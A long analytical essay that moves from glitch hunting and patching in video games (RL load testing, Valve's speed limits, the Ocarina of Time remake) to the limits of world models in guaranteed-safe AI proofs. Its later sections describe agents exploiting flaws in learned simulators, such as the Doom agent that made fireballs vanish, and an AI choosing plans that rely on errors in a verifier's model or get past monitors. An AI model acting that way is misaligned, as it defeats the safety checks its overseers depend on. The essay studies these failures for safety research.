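In *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022) planted performance bugs, places where a game slows down, in two games. They put four in *Ms. Pac-Man*, one at each of four gates, and two in *CartPole*, a game about balancing a pole on a cart, one on each side of the starting point. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent earned reward only for playing well. A second agent also earned 50 points the first time it reached each bug in an episode, or single play of the game. Eating a dot in *Ms. Pac-Man* earned 1 point. A third agent acted at random.

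The third test used the racing game *SuperTuxKart*, with no planted errors. In it, the second agent earned extra reward wherever the game took unusually long to draw a frame.

| Agent | Episodes with all four bugs, *Ms. Pac-Man* | Episodes with both bugs, *CartPole* | Slow places found, *SuperTuxKart* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for bugs | 879 | 102 | 173 |
| Ordinary RL | 25 | 5 | 33 |
| Random | 1 | 0 | 90 |

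The first two columns show the average number of episodes per 1,000 in which an agent found all the bugs, not how many bugs it missed over a whole test. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the ordinary agent found all four bugs in about 25 episodes, so it had missed none after 1,000. The extra reward only made the finds more frequent.

The planted bugs were also unusually easy to learn. To save time, the researchers didn't slow the game down, and the training program counted a bug as found whenever the agent entered the right area. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to visit four places with a 50-point reward each, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent would find a fault that nobody knew about. Tufano and colleagues present this part of their work only as a proof of concept.

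In *SuperTuxKart*, the random agent found nearly three times as many slow places as the ordinary one, although it had done worst in the other games. It revisited each slow place 829 times on average, compared with 89 for the rewarded agent, which suggests it covered a small area thoroughly. The total number of slow places is unknown, so the 173 that were found don't give a miss rate.

Planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones, partly because someone has to think of them first, so they belong to familiar kinds. They usually need one simple trigger, such as entering an area, while the Moat Door Skip needs six flaws in the right order. Researchers also tend to choose clear cases. Yu and colleagues, for example, selected test frames in which the glitch was plainly visible. An experimenter can also record automatically when an agent reaches a planted bug, which removes the oracle problem.

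An estimate based on planted bugs can be badly wrong if natural bugs are harder to find. In an invented example, a tester finds 18 of 20 planted bugs and 45 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the tester has found 90 per cent of the natural bugs, so there are 45/0.9 = 50 in total and the tester has missed 5. If natural bugs are only half as likely to be found, there are 45/0.45 = 100 and the tester has missed 55.

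### Agents and human testers on the same bugs

Ariyurek and colleagues made three grid games with 12 levels and 45 bugs, and collected 427 recordings of people testing them. They compared the human testers with two kinds of agent. The "synthetic" agents received goals from the graph of the game's story, along with actions to try that shouldn't work, such as walking through a wall. The "human-like" agents received goals that a program had inferred from the recordings. A record of what an agent had already tried stopped it from earning the same reward repeatedly by hitting one wall.

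Ariyurek and colleagues report that both kinds of agent could compete with the human testers at finding bugs, and that imitating the testers' goals improved the results. In a grid game, a character moves one square at a time, so a tester can't exploit fractions of a pixel or build-ups of speed. The synthetic agents also started with a description of what the player should and shouldn't be able to do, which speedrunners rarely have. The result is therefore good evidence that agents can take over routine checks, but weak evidence that they can find the glitches that take players decades to discover.

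### Estimating the total from two searches

Testers can also estimate the number of errors without planting any, using capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed for counting animals. Two searchers work independently, and the overlap between their finds indicates how many errors both have missed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that searcher A finds 40 bugs and searcher B finds 30, with 20 in common. B found 20 of A's 40 bugs, or half. If B is equally good at finding the rest, B's 30 bugs are half of all the bugs, so there are about 60. In general, if the searchers find n₁ and n₂ bugs with m in common, the estimated total is

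N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the two searchers have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different bugs, so about 10 of the estimated 60 remain unfound. Chance alone makes the estimate of 60 uncertain. If there are 60 bugs and the searchers find 40 and 30 of them, they will usually have between 17 and 23 in common, which gives estimates of the total from 71 down to 52.

Shared blind spots cause a larger error. If another 60 bugs exist that neither searcher can find, all three counts stay the same and the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 120. Two agents that can change their inputs only every fifth frame would both miss any bug that needs different buttons on consecutive frames. Two searchers with the same oracle also share a blind spot. If both report only crashes, neither will report that it walked through a wall.

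Even if the searchers work independently, the estimate is too low when they find the same bugs difficult. Suppose a game has 40 easy bugs and 60 hard ones, and each searcher finds 80 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Each finds 32 + 6 = 38 bugs. They have about 26 in common, nearly all of them easy, so the estimate is 38 × 38 / 26 ≈ 55. Together they have found about 50, so they would conclude that about 5 remain, when about 50 do.

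If the searchers look for different things, the estimate is too high instead. If A were a speedrunner and B a studio tester, they might have only 5 bugs in common, and the formula would give 240. Players' glitch lists also suit this method poorly, because players tell each other what they find and mostly record errors that save time or amuse them.

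## What happens after an error is repaired

Finding an error helps only if someone can then fix it. Suppose players can walk through a wall because the designers forgot to give it collision. Adding collision to that wall fixes only that instance, but changing the level editor so that it automatically gives every wall collision fixes the cause and prevents the same mistake elsewhere. Either change could also introduce a new error, such as trapping characters who stand too close to a wall. Finding and fixing errors makes an engine more correct only while repairs remove more errors than they add, and the engine improves much faster when repairs fix causes.

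### Valve's speed limits

*Half-Life* inherited *Quake*'s air-acceleration rule, which makes bunny hopping possible. Valve's published movement code keeps the rule but adds a check when the player jumps. If the player's total speed is above 1.7 times the maximum, the code cuts it to about 1.1 times the maximum. With a maximum of 320 units a second, a player who jumps at 550 drops to about 354, but one who jumps at 540 loses nothing. The check measures the right quantity, |v|, so it stops extreme speeds. Players can still exceed the maximum by up to 70 per cent because the air-acceleration rule is unchanged.

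Valve tried a stricter limit in *The Orange Box*, a collection that included *Portal* and a new version of *Half-Life 2*. SourceRuns' *Accelerated Hop*, a wiki page for speedrunners, dates a new flaw to its release on 10 October 2007. When a player jumps at a speed v above the limit L, the game pushes the player backwards to bring the speed down to L, which takes a push of v − L. But according to the Valve Developer Community, the company's wiki for developers, the game works out "backwards" from the direction the player is facing, when it should use the direction of travel. A player who turns round in mid-air and jumps again while flying backwards gets the push in the direction of travel. The new speed is

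v + (v − L) = 2v − L

The excess over the limit therefore doubles with every jump. The table shows this for an invented limit of 300 and a starting speed of 320, ignoring friction.

| Jumps | Speed when facing forwards | Speed when facing backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 |
| 1 | 300 | 340 |
| 2 | 300 | 380 |
| 3 | 300 | 460 |
| 4 | 300 | 620 |
| 5 | 300 | 940 |

In accelerated back hopping, each jump adds more speed than the last, as in Mario's backwards long jump, whereas in *Quake* the gain per frame shrinks as the player speeds up. SourceRuns reports a speed of more than 700 units a second for the first backward jump after a good run-up, and its *Accelerated Back Hopping* describes the technique as significantly faster than the bunny hopping it replaced.

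SourceRuns attributes the error to the player's keys, while Valve's wiki attributes it to the direction of view. Both explanations fit if the game treats players as moving the way they face unless they are holding "back". That would explain why runners let go of both keys before a backward jump. It would also explain why players can gain speed by holding "back" while hopping forwards. Momentum Mod, a fan-made game that reproduces the error on purpose, describes this technique in *Ahop*.

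Bunny hopping is harder in Valve's later games but still possible. According to OpenAG's *Accelerated Hop*, the backward version still works in *Half-Life: Alyx* (2020) if the player starts the game without a virtual reality headset.

Popular accounts of these repairs can be unreliable. In *Glitches augment games*, CritPoints traces strafe jumping to *Quake II* rounding speeds up to whole numbers, but the acceleration function contains no rounding and produces excess speed without it. CritPoints also writes that Valve ended bunny hopping by setting air acceleration to zero. That would stop players from steering in the air, yet CritPoints describes players of *Team Fortress 2*, another *Orange Box* game, curving round corners in mid-air.

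### Strafe jumping in *Quake III*

John Carmack, id Software's lead programmer, wanted to remove strafe jumping from *Quake III Arena*. In a public development diary on 3 June 1999, which Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin quote, he called it "an exploitable bug" and wrote that players having practised it hard did not justify keeping it. He thought characters modelled on action heroes shouldn't hop down a hallway like rabbits. He had already tried to fix it, but the fix changed ordinary running in a way he disliked.

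That repair was probably the version id left disabled in the code with the comment that it "feels bad". It stops steering from adding speed, but it has side effects. Suppose an explosion throws a player forward at 800 units a second while they are holding "forward". The working code doesn't change their speed. The disabled version pushes them towards the running speed of 320, slowing them by 2.56 units a second in each 8-millisecond frame, or by 320 over the first second. They could stop the loss by letting go of the key. This version also acts on vertical speed, so holding "forward" would pull a rising player down and slow a falling one. On the ground, each sideways push would take away some forward speed, which may be the change in running that Carmack disliked.

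Carmack had reason to be careful. In 1998 an id programmer rewrote *Quake II*'s movement code in an update, giving players more control in the air and higher jumps from ramps. After players complained, Carmack conceded that small changes to the physics can have many unintended effects, and the next day id let each server's operator choose whether to use the new code. Valve later did something similar with bunny hopping. Its *Product Update* lists a new server setting that allows it and is off by default.

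Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin conclude that strafe jumping survived largely because players argued for it. Carmack's diary only partly supports this. Players' messages had persuaded him that a single immediate jump after landing might matter to the game, but he still wanted to remove strafe jumping. His own dislike of the repair may have mattered as much as the players' protests.

Level designers then made maps that relied on the error. On one well-known map, a player can reach a powerful gun in under 3 seconds by strafe jumping from a bridge, compared with 10 to 15 by the normal route. *Quake Live*, a 2010 version of the game, has official lessons in the technique. By then, repairing the error would have broken maps that worked as their designers intended. A test oracle based on what id wanted would have reported strafe jumping as an error in 1999 and accepted it in 2010, although the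 code had barely changed.

### The remake of *Ocarina of Time*

A studio that remakes a game can replace faulty code instead of patching it. *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (1998) has so many glitches that runners can finish it in just over ten minutes, according to NodoZone's *Zelda* (2026). Nintendo released a remake for the Switch 2 on 5 November 2026, and about a month later runners had found ways to finish it in under two hours. The difference in times doesn't show how much safer the new code is, since players have had 28 years to search the original.

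NodoZone reports that some of the original's glitches no longer work in the remake but doesn't list them. Others depended on how the hero, Link, automatically jumps when he runs off an edge, and GamesRadar+ reports that these have changed. At least one old trick, the "Hookshot Jump" used to get onto buildings, seemed to still work.

Players found new tricks within three days. The remake has a jump button, which Kotzer (2026), in *Speedrunners Are Already Breaking The Legend Of Zelda*, called the most obvious place to look for glitches. By quickly switching between items in mid-air, a player could make Link jump repeatedly without landing. Another trick, "actor jumping", uses objects that can move, such as chests and gravestones. The player stands on the object, shoots it, and presses the lock-on button while it moves, and the game throws Link into the air (Hendriks, 2026, *Springen in Ocarina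 of Time Remake biedt speedrunners nieuwe manieren*). Players used such tricks to get Link into the Shadow Temple as a child, although he is meant to go there as an adult.

Nintendo released its first repairs on 26 November, in version 1.1.2. The release notes mention one broken quest and "several issues". Gaming Reinvented's *Ocarina of Time Remake Update Fixes Speedrun Tech* (2026) reported that the update also removed the endless jump, actor jumping, a way of hovering indefinitely and a warp near the end of the game. This made every existing speedrun route impossible. NodoZone says the next version removed the endless jump, but Gaming Reinvented had reported its removal four days before that version came out.

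In *Ocarina of Time*, players could still escape from a treasure chest minigame by talking to its shopkeeper from the edge of the area where he responds. They used this to set up another glitch that skipped about 90 per cent of the Shadow Temple. On 1 December, Nintendo made the shopkeeper's area smaller. According to Gaming Reinvented's *Ocarina of Time Update Patches More Speedrun Tech* (2026), this removed the escape and every trick that depended on it. Repairing one error can therefore disable tricks that combine it with others.

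The update may not have fully repaired the escape "at its source", as Gaming Reinvented claims it did. The smaller area prevents players from starting the trick with this shopkeeper, but another character might allow the same escape if the game still lets a player walk away from a minigame during a conversation. Runners can also keep the old version, as Gaming Reinvented advised. By 4 December, they were already looking for the next gap, according to Qué!'s *Los speedrunners de Zelda Ocarina of Time, en pie de guerra* (2026).

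Nintendo's repairs of old glitches may not have caused the new ones, because the remake also added features such as the jump button. *Tears of the Kingdom*, a 2023 *Zelda* game, provides clearer evidence about updates. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Version Differences* lists 22 glitches that Nintendo had removed from the game by October 2023. Players could still perform two of them by another method, so Nintendo had repaired only an instance of the error in those cases. For the other 20, either Nintendo had repaired the cause or nobody had found another method. One of the 22, "Midair Item Transmutation", didn't work in version 1.0, so an early update must have introduced it before version 1.1.2 removed it. A second glitch was also missing from version 1.0 and isn't listed among those removed later.

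### How often repairs fail

Truelove, de Almeida and Ahmed (2021), in *We'll Fix It in Post*, looked for failed repairs in the update notes of 30 popular PC games. They classified 12,122 fixes from 723 updates and searched for repeated fixes. A program picked out pairs of lines at least 90 per cent similar, and the researchers checked them by hand. For example, the August 2019 notes for *Warframe* listed a fix for a bug that stopped players completing a certain test after falling off its starting platform, and the September notes contained an identical line.

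Crashes recurred most often, and the next two most common types were graphics errors and wrongly triggered events. Camera errors and two other types never recurred. Truelove and colleagues don't state what share of all repairs failed, and their method would miss many failures. A developer may describe the second repair in different words or leave it out of the notes, as Nintendo did with its *Ocarina of Time* repairs. The method also can't detect a repair that causes a different error, because the two descriptions won't match.

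Truelove and colleagues also surveyed 47 developers, some of whom described repairs that fixed only one instance of a problem. One explained that when a function crashes because another part of the program gave it bad data, it is easier to correct that part than to check every part that uses the function. Another wrote that old bugs return with new features because someone had fixed one particular interaction instead of making the features themselves more robust. A colleague can also undo a repair by accident when combining two versions of the code.

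A simple model shows how much these failures matter. Suppose a game has N errors, and each attempted repair removes one with probability s and adds r new ones on average. The number of attempts needed is then about

N / (s − r)

With 100 errors, s = 0.9 and r = 0.2, that comes to 143 attempts. If r rises to 0.6, the total is 333, and if r is as large as s, the work never ends. There seem to be no measurements of s and r for games. The model also assumes that testers find every error and that designers stop adding features. In practice, each repair changes the game, and a learning agent may need retraining before it can search again.

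### Low stakes and cheap patches

Limited budgets may explain these incomplete repairs better than the difficulty of repair does. A glitch in a single-player game harms nobody, and many players enjoy it, so a studio has little reason to pay for a thorough solution. The history of Valve's speed limit fits this explanation. Many players found the backward jump, so more testing would probably have caught it before release, and Valve had more than 12 years to correct it before *Half-Life: Alyx*. Truelove and colleagues found that the share of fixes released in urgent updates was smaller for exploits than for any other type of bug. Muratori did put in the effort with the movement code of *The Witness*, and he replaced the whole faulty system.

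Crashes are harder to explain this way. Studios treat them as serious, and 38 per cent of the crash fixes in the study (219 of 580) were in urgent updates, the highest share of any type. Yet crashes recurred more than any other type. This may be partly because players notice and report a crash that comes back, while a failed repair of an obscure exploit can go unnoticed. Haste may also contribute, and one developer blamed managers who don't allow enough time for testing. But developers said they often can't reproduce the state that causes a crash, or test all the ways in which parts of a game interact. More money would pay for more attempts at both, but it wouldn't reduce the number of possible interactions.

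## How far the record applies to world models used in safety proofs

Game studios can wait for players to find an error and then repair it, because the error does little harm in the meantime. With a powerful AI system the first failure could be serious, so some researchers want a proof of safety before the system acts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a design with three parts:

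- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs would affect the world.
- A safety specification describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the outputs against the specification within the model. It produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

In one of their examples, an AI system screens DNA orders. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. The verifier has to show that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a set limit.

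A safety proof is about the world model, so a lot depends on how people build that model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide. A black-box simulator learned from data ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. A specification that holds in every possible world ranks highest, and it needs no world model.

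The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this design through a £59 million programme to build a "gatekeeper", which would use a formal world model and safety specifications to check the plans of other AI agents (ARIA, 2025). Dalrymple later explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems because general ones were improving faster than expected. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million moved to tools for modelling and proof, and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme, which ends in late 2027, is starting with cybersecurity, where Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

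### The argument from games

Researchers have already compared errors in world models to glitches. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) lists speedrunning among cases where a poorly chosen approximation can compromise safety. Someone who doubts the proposal could set out the comparison like this:

1. Large simulators contain errors that their builders' tests miss.
2. People and programs that search a simulator for an advantage find some of these errors.
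3. A world model detailed enough for a safety proof would also contain errors.
4. An AI system looking for good plans would tend to choose plans that rely on those errors.
5. Such a plan could satisfy the specification in the model and still cause harm in reality.

Therefore, the argument concludes, a proof within a world model provides little assurance about the world.

The record supports the first two premises directly, at least for games. Players were still finding new exploits in *Super Mario Bros.* 40 years after its release. The other three premises need evidence from outside games.

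### Two ways to match a game to a proof

A glitch works for a speedrunner because the engine alone determines what happens in the game. When Mario runs through a parallel universe, there is no real level outside the game where he would hit a wall. A world model, however, is wrong when it differs from the world it represents. If a robot's model omits a wall, the robot can plan a route through that wall, but it will hit the real one if it follows the route. Tool-assisted runs that work on an emulator but fail on the console are closer to this case than ordinary glitches are.

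An exploit that works only in the model gains the AI system nothing in reality, but it can still be dangerous. Suppose a warehouse robot may move a stack of crates only if the verifier shows that no crate can hit a person. In the model, a partition beside the aisle stops falling crates, but the real partition is a curtain. A plan that tips the stack against the partition would satisfy the specification in the model but could injure someone in reality, even though the proof contains no mistake.

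The opposite error would do less damage. If the real partition is solid and the model leaves it out, the verifier may reject a safe plan, which wastes time but hurts nobody. A list of every difference between a model and reality would therefore overstate the danger, which comes only from differences that make an unsafe plan look safe.

The comparison works better if the engine stands for reality and the designers' expectations stand for the world model. Someone could have validly deduced from what the designers of *Super Mario 64* expected that nobody would enter the castle basement without a key. The Moat Door Skip proved this false because the engine allowed things the designers hadn't expected. Players have also used things that few people would include in a model of a game, such as a smudge on the disc.

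This version also has a weakness, because the designers' expectations are a poor substitute for a model that experts have audited. Those expectations were mostly unwritten, and nobody checked them for gaps or tried to make them cautious.

### An agent trained in a copy of *Doom*

An experiment with *Doom* shows what can happen when an agent searches a model and then acts in the world the model represents. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used a level in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of more than 750 counts as solving the level.

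1. An agent that acted at random played the real game 10,000 times.
2. One neural network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers.
3. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current numbers, the agent's action and a memory of earlier steps. This network served as a copy of the game.
4. A small controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers trained entirely inside the copy.
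5. Ha and Schmidhuber then let the controller play the real game.

This copy came entirely from recorded play, whereas Chef_Stef had rebuilt *Arkanoid* from its machine code. It didn't keep the number of monsters right. In early experiments, the agent found a way to move that stopped the monsters from shooting at all in some games. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. The controller could also read the second network's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

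They then changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the copy chooses its next state. A higher temperature means more randomness.

| Temperature | Average score in the copy | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent acting at random averaged 210 in the real game. The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures scored slightly lower, despite nearly perfect scores in the copy.

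A model's flaws can mislead a planner that isn't searching for them. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the copy never shot, whatever the agent did, so a verifier using that copy would have approved any plan, including standing still. In the early experiments, by contrast, the agent had to find particular movements that stopped the fireballs.

More randomness helped because a trick that depends on an exact prediction stops working when the prediction varies. At a temperature of 1.15, the copy was harder than the real game, so the agent scored higher in the real game. At 1.30, the copy was so hard that the agent learned less, although its real scores also varied much less. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by testing controllers in the real game. Someone who needs a proof before the system acts would have to justify the temperature in another way.

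### Newer learned models

In *PlayWorld* (2026), robotics researchers found similar failures when they further trained robot controllers inside larger models, which predict video of a robot at work. In several comparison runs, a controller learned actions that earned high rewards in the model but were useless or nonsensical in reality. Its performance seemed to improve in the model while its success rate on the real robot fell. This happened most when the controller kept returning to a narrow set of high-reward states. A model trained on the robot's own unsupervised play represented contact between objects better, and controllers trained in it also improved on the real robot.

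*WoVR* (2026) shows a robot arm that grasps an object in a model's prediction but fails to grasp it in reality. Its method restricts how training uses such unreliable predictions, and controllers trained this way improved on several real robots. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of exploitation on one simulated task, swinging up a jointed pendulum. The predicted rewards were close to the actual ones, probably because the program predicted only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. These results support the fourth premise as a description of a common tendency, but exploitation isn't inevitable.

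*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that A earns more than B in the model but less in reality. If policies can vary continuously, every model has such a pair unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or all policies earn the same in one of the two. This is true even among policies that are close to the best.

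Many of these misrankings are too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan if its designer tolerates some error. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any state and action, from 0 for a perfect model to 1 for a completely wrong prediction. Let ε be the largest misranking the designer will accept, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The safe horizon, in steps, is

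H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

For ε = 1, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model with δ = 0.0001 then has a safe horizon of 101 steps, less than two seconds at 60 steps a second. A one-hour horizon would require a δ of about 2 in 100 billion. These are worst-case figures, and a particular model may remain reliable for much longer.

The formula depends on the largest error, not the average. If the model treats one solid wall as open, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is two steps, even if every other prediction is perfect. Glitches are often errors of this kind, where the designers' expectation is completely wrong in a few rare states, so average accuracy in ordinary use would reveal little about them.

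Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, tried to repair such errors. In their example, a model lets an agent clip through a wall and reach its goal in 3 steps instead of 7. A person might choose the short route if asked which is better, but would choose the long one if asked which is physically realistic. Their method uses the second question, mostly for places where the model is least certain. In their tests, a program that had the true maze made the comparisons in place of people. After 1,600 comparisons, the share of moves that the model predicted correctly rose from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent in small mazes and from 87.9 to 94.9 per cent in larger ones. A few per cent of the predictions were still wrong, so the largest error may not have shrunk.

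These results also have limited bearing on safety proofs. The theorem is about ranking policies by reward, in models that assign a single probability to each outcome. A safety proof needs only a model that never makes an unsafe plan look safe, and a very cautious model could meet that requirement while ranking plans badly. The review *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that there is much less direct evidence about the safety of world models than evidence from neighbouring fields such as robotics.

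### Errors in verified software

Nobody tried to prove that the games in this record were correct. Many of them also had to run fast on slow consoles, so programmers took shortcuts such as the 16-bit floor search in *Super Mario 64*. The third premise therefore needs evidence from software that its builders tried to prove correct.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and exchange messages. All three had machine-checked proofs, but reading and testing the code revealed 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers.

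The bugs were in the specification, the tools, and a layer of code that connects the verified part to the rest of the computer. None was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers cooperate. The researchers say they spent more than eight months on the work and searched specifically for protocol bugs (quoted in Faria 2017, a mailing-list discussion of the study). Lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out that a specification can be too weak, for example by not requiring the system to carry out each request at most once. A bank's system could then make the same payment twice and still meet the specification.

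The study contrasts this with unverified systems, in which people have found protocol bugs. Jones (2017) objected in the same discussion that verified systems should be compared with systems that had received the same resources but used other techniques. This objection is reasonable for claims about value for money, but it doesn't change where the 16 bugs were.

Tests of CompCert produced a similar result. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that its machine code does what the source code specifies. Csmith, a program that writes random C programs to test compilers, found hundreds of errors in ordinary compilers. In CompCert, it found errors only in parts that the proof didn't cover. After those errors were fixed, Csmith used about six years of processor time without finding a case in which CompCert generated wrong code.

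One of the CompCert errors was a flaw in a world model. The proof relied on a description of the PowerPC processor that left out the 16-bit limit on one instruction's offset. CompCert generated that instruction with an offset of −44,432, which was valid in the model but exceeds the processor's limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so the error did no damage.

Verified software components have also withstood prolonged attacks by professional testers, in a US defence programme that Ammann cites. The attacks were on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. Proof can therefore remove almost all errors from the part it covers. The remaining errors are in the specification and in assumptions about everything the proof doesn't cover, which Ammann says people have to examine especially carefully.

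People can check assumptions about a processor against its manual, but there is no manual for biology or human behaviour. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that testing and proof can narrow the gap between a model and the world but can't certify that the gap is closed, because any formal description of the world is another model. It makes an exception for worlds with explicit boundaries. A proof about *Super Mario 64*, for example, could use the game's own code as its model and would need assumptions only about the console.

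Using AI to write world models adds another source of error. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested game models written by language models. Of 135 candidates, 134 passed a mechanical validity check, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version. The errors included an invented bid level. Exact matching is a strict test, because two models can differ in form and still lead to the same decisions. But the safety measures come from the world model, so a mistake in it can change the result even if the planner works perfectly.

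*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) discusses the same gap in logic problems and says the gap could affect the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from formal statements, but not that those statements mean the same as the original text.

### Cautious models and limits on error

The main reply to the fifth premise is that a model can be inexact and still be safe to use. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the true temperature is 43, the prediction is vague but correct. More generally, a model is cautious in this sense if the outcomes it allows include everything that could really happen, even if they also include things that couldn't.

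A model of the warehouse that made no assumption about the partition would include the possibility that a crate falls through it. The verifier would then reject the plan to tip the stack, whether the partition was a wall or a curtain. Including extra outcomes like this doesn't invalidate a safety proof, but each one may rule out a useful plan. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model would contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and a plan would have to be safe whichever behaviours occurred.

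But someone has to realise that an outcome is possible before a model can include it. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2002 experiment in which a program evolved electronic circuits on a real circuit board. The goal was a steady signal of 25,000 cycles a second, and the researchers had removed the capacitors that normally control the timing. One circuit scored almost perfectly by using the board's metal tracks as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, without generating a steady signal of its own. A model with generous error limits for every component would still have missed this if it left out radio waves.

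A program searching only within such a model couldn't have found the trick either. The danger is greater if the AI system has learned about the world from other sources and can predict effects that the verifier's model leaves out. Like a speedrunner who understands a game better than its designers do, it could then choose actions because of those effects.

Designers can also allow for the chance that the model is wrong, using a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps, the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000.

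The formula is correct, but the limit on ε has to hold for the plans the system chooses. An error rate measured during ordinary use may be far too low if pursuing good scores leads the system into unusual states. This happened with the copy of *Doom*, which had learned from random play and made its worst predictions in the states the trained agent reached.

For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend running a monitor that compares what happens with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup system that takes over if the two differ. Ammann describes a version in which the main system may continue only while the backup could still bring everything to a safe state. The proof then only has to cover the next few steps.

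Like the automated checks for glitches in games, such a monitor would miss an error in anything it didn't measure. It also helps only if there is still time to recover. A backup system can stop a car after the first wrong prediction, but it can't undo the release of a pathogen.

### Choosing a plan without looking for errors

Unlike speedrunners, an AI system may not be looking for glitches, but the fourth premise doesn't require that it is, because choosing the plan with the best score can be enough to find them. Suppose a planner compares a million plans that satisfy the specification in its model, and ten of them do so only because of errors in the model. A random choice would pick one of those ten once in 100,000 times. But if the errors also give those plans the best scores, by making them look cheaper or faster, a planner that chooses the best score will pick one of them every time.

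To reduce this pressure, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. For some tasks, Ammann suggests also proving that there is only one correct solution, so that the AI system could only give that answer or refuse. This would work for a mathematical problem with one answer, but not for managing a warehouse or a hospital, where many plans are acceptable.

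Other considerations make the premise stronger for future AI systems than it was for games. The proposal is meant for systems that are likely to search much better than the people and programs in this record. They could also take many more kinds of action than a player with a gamepad, and these can combine in ways that nobody has modelled. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends testing a learned simulator by checking whether a controller can exploit it. Like glitch hunting, such a test can show that a model has errors but not that it has none.

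### Defenders and critics

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape but does not believe its central claims. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that screening biological sequences in this way would require far more knowledge of biology and quantum chemistry than we have today, and says that about 40 per cent of human RNA is still unexplained. In a comment on Ammann's reply to critics, Hatfield-Dodds rejects the idea that anyone could build useful cautious models for such problems and calls the proposal "vaporware". Hatfield-Dodds adds that monitoring a running system is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if people really had a guarantee.

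The last remark is too strong as a criticism of the proposal as Dalrymple and colleagues define it. Their guarantee applies only within the model, so checking the model against reality still makes sense. But the criticism is fair to make of anyone who presents the proof as a guarantee about the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system could cause a catastrophe through complicated plans only if it could reliably predict their results, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This shows at most that the AI system itself would have such a model. People would still need one they could read and check, and the system's own model might be neither readable nor conservative in its predictions.

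Ammann also points out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. A formal model at least makes them explicit, so others can examine them. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it is certain to succeed or would solve every problem with AI.

Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI* and argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Tegmark's example of progress is a program that turns what a neural network has learned into ordinary code. The researchers then proved that the code adds numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. This proof is about software and needs hardly any model of the outside world.

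Hatfield-Dodds would like to see a demonstration and accepts that it might prove the critics wrong. ARIA's work on cybersecurity may not settle the disagreement, because Hatfield-Dodds already considers formal methods suitable for closed, well-understood systems. Testing the disputed claim would require a useful model of something like human biology, and people or programs at least as determined as speedrunners to search it for errors.
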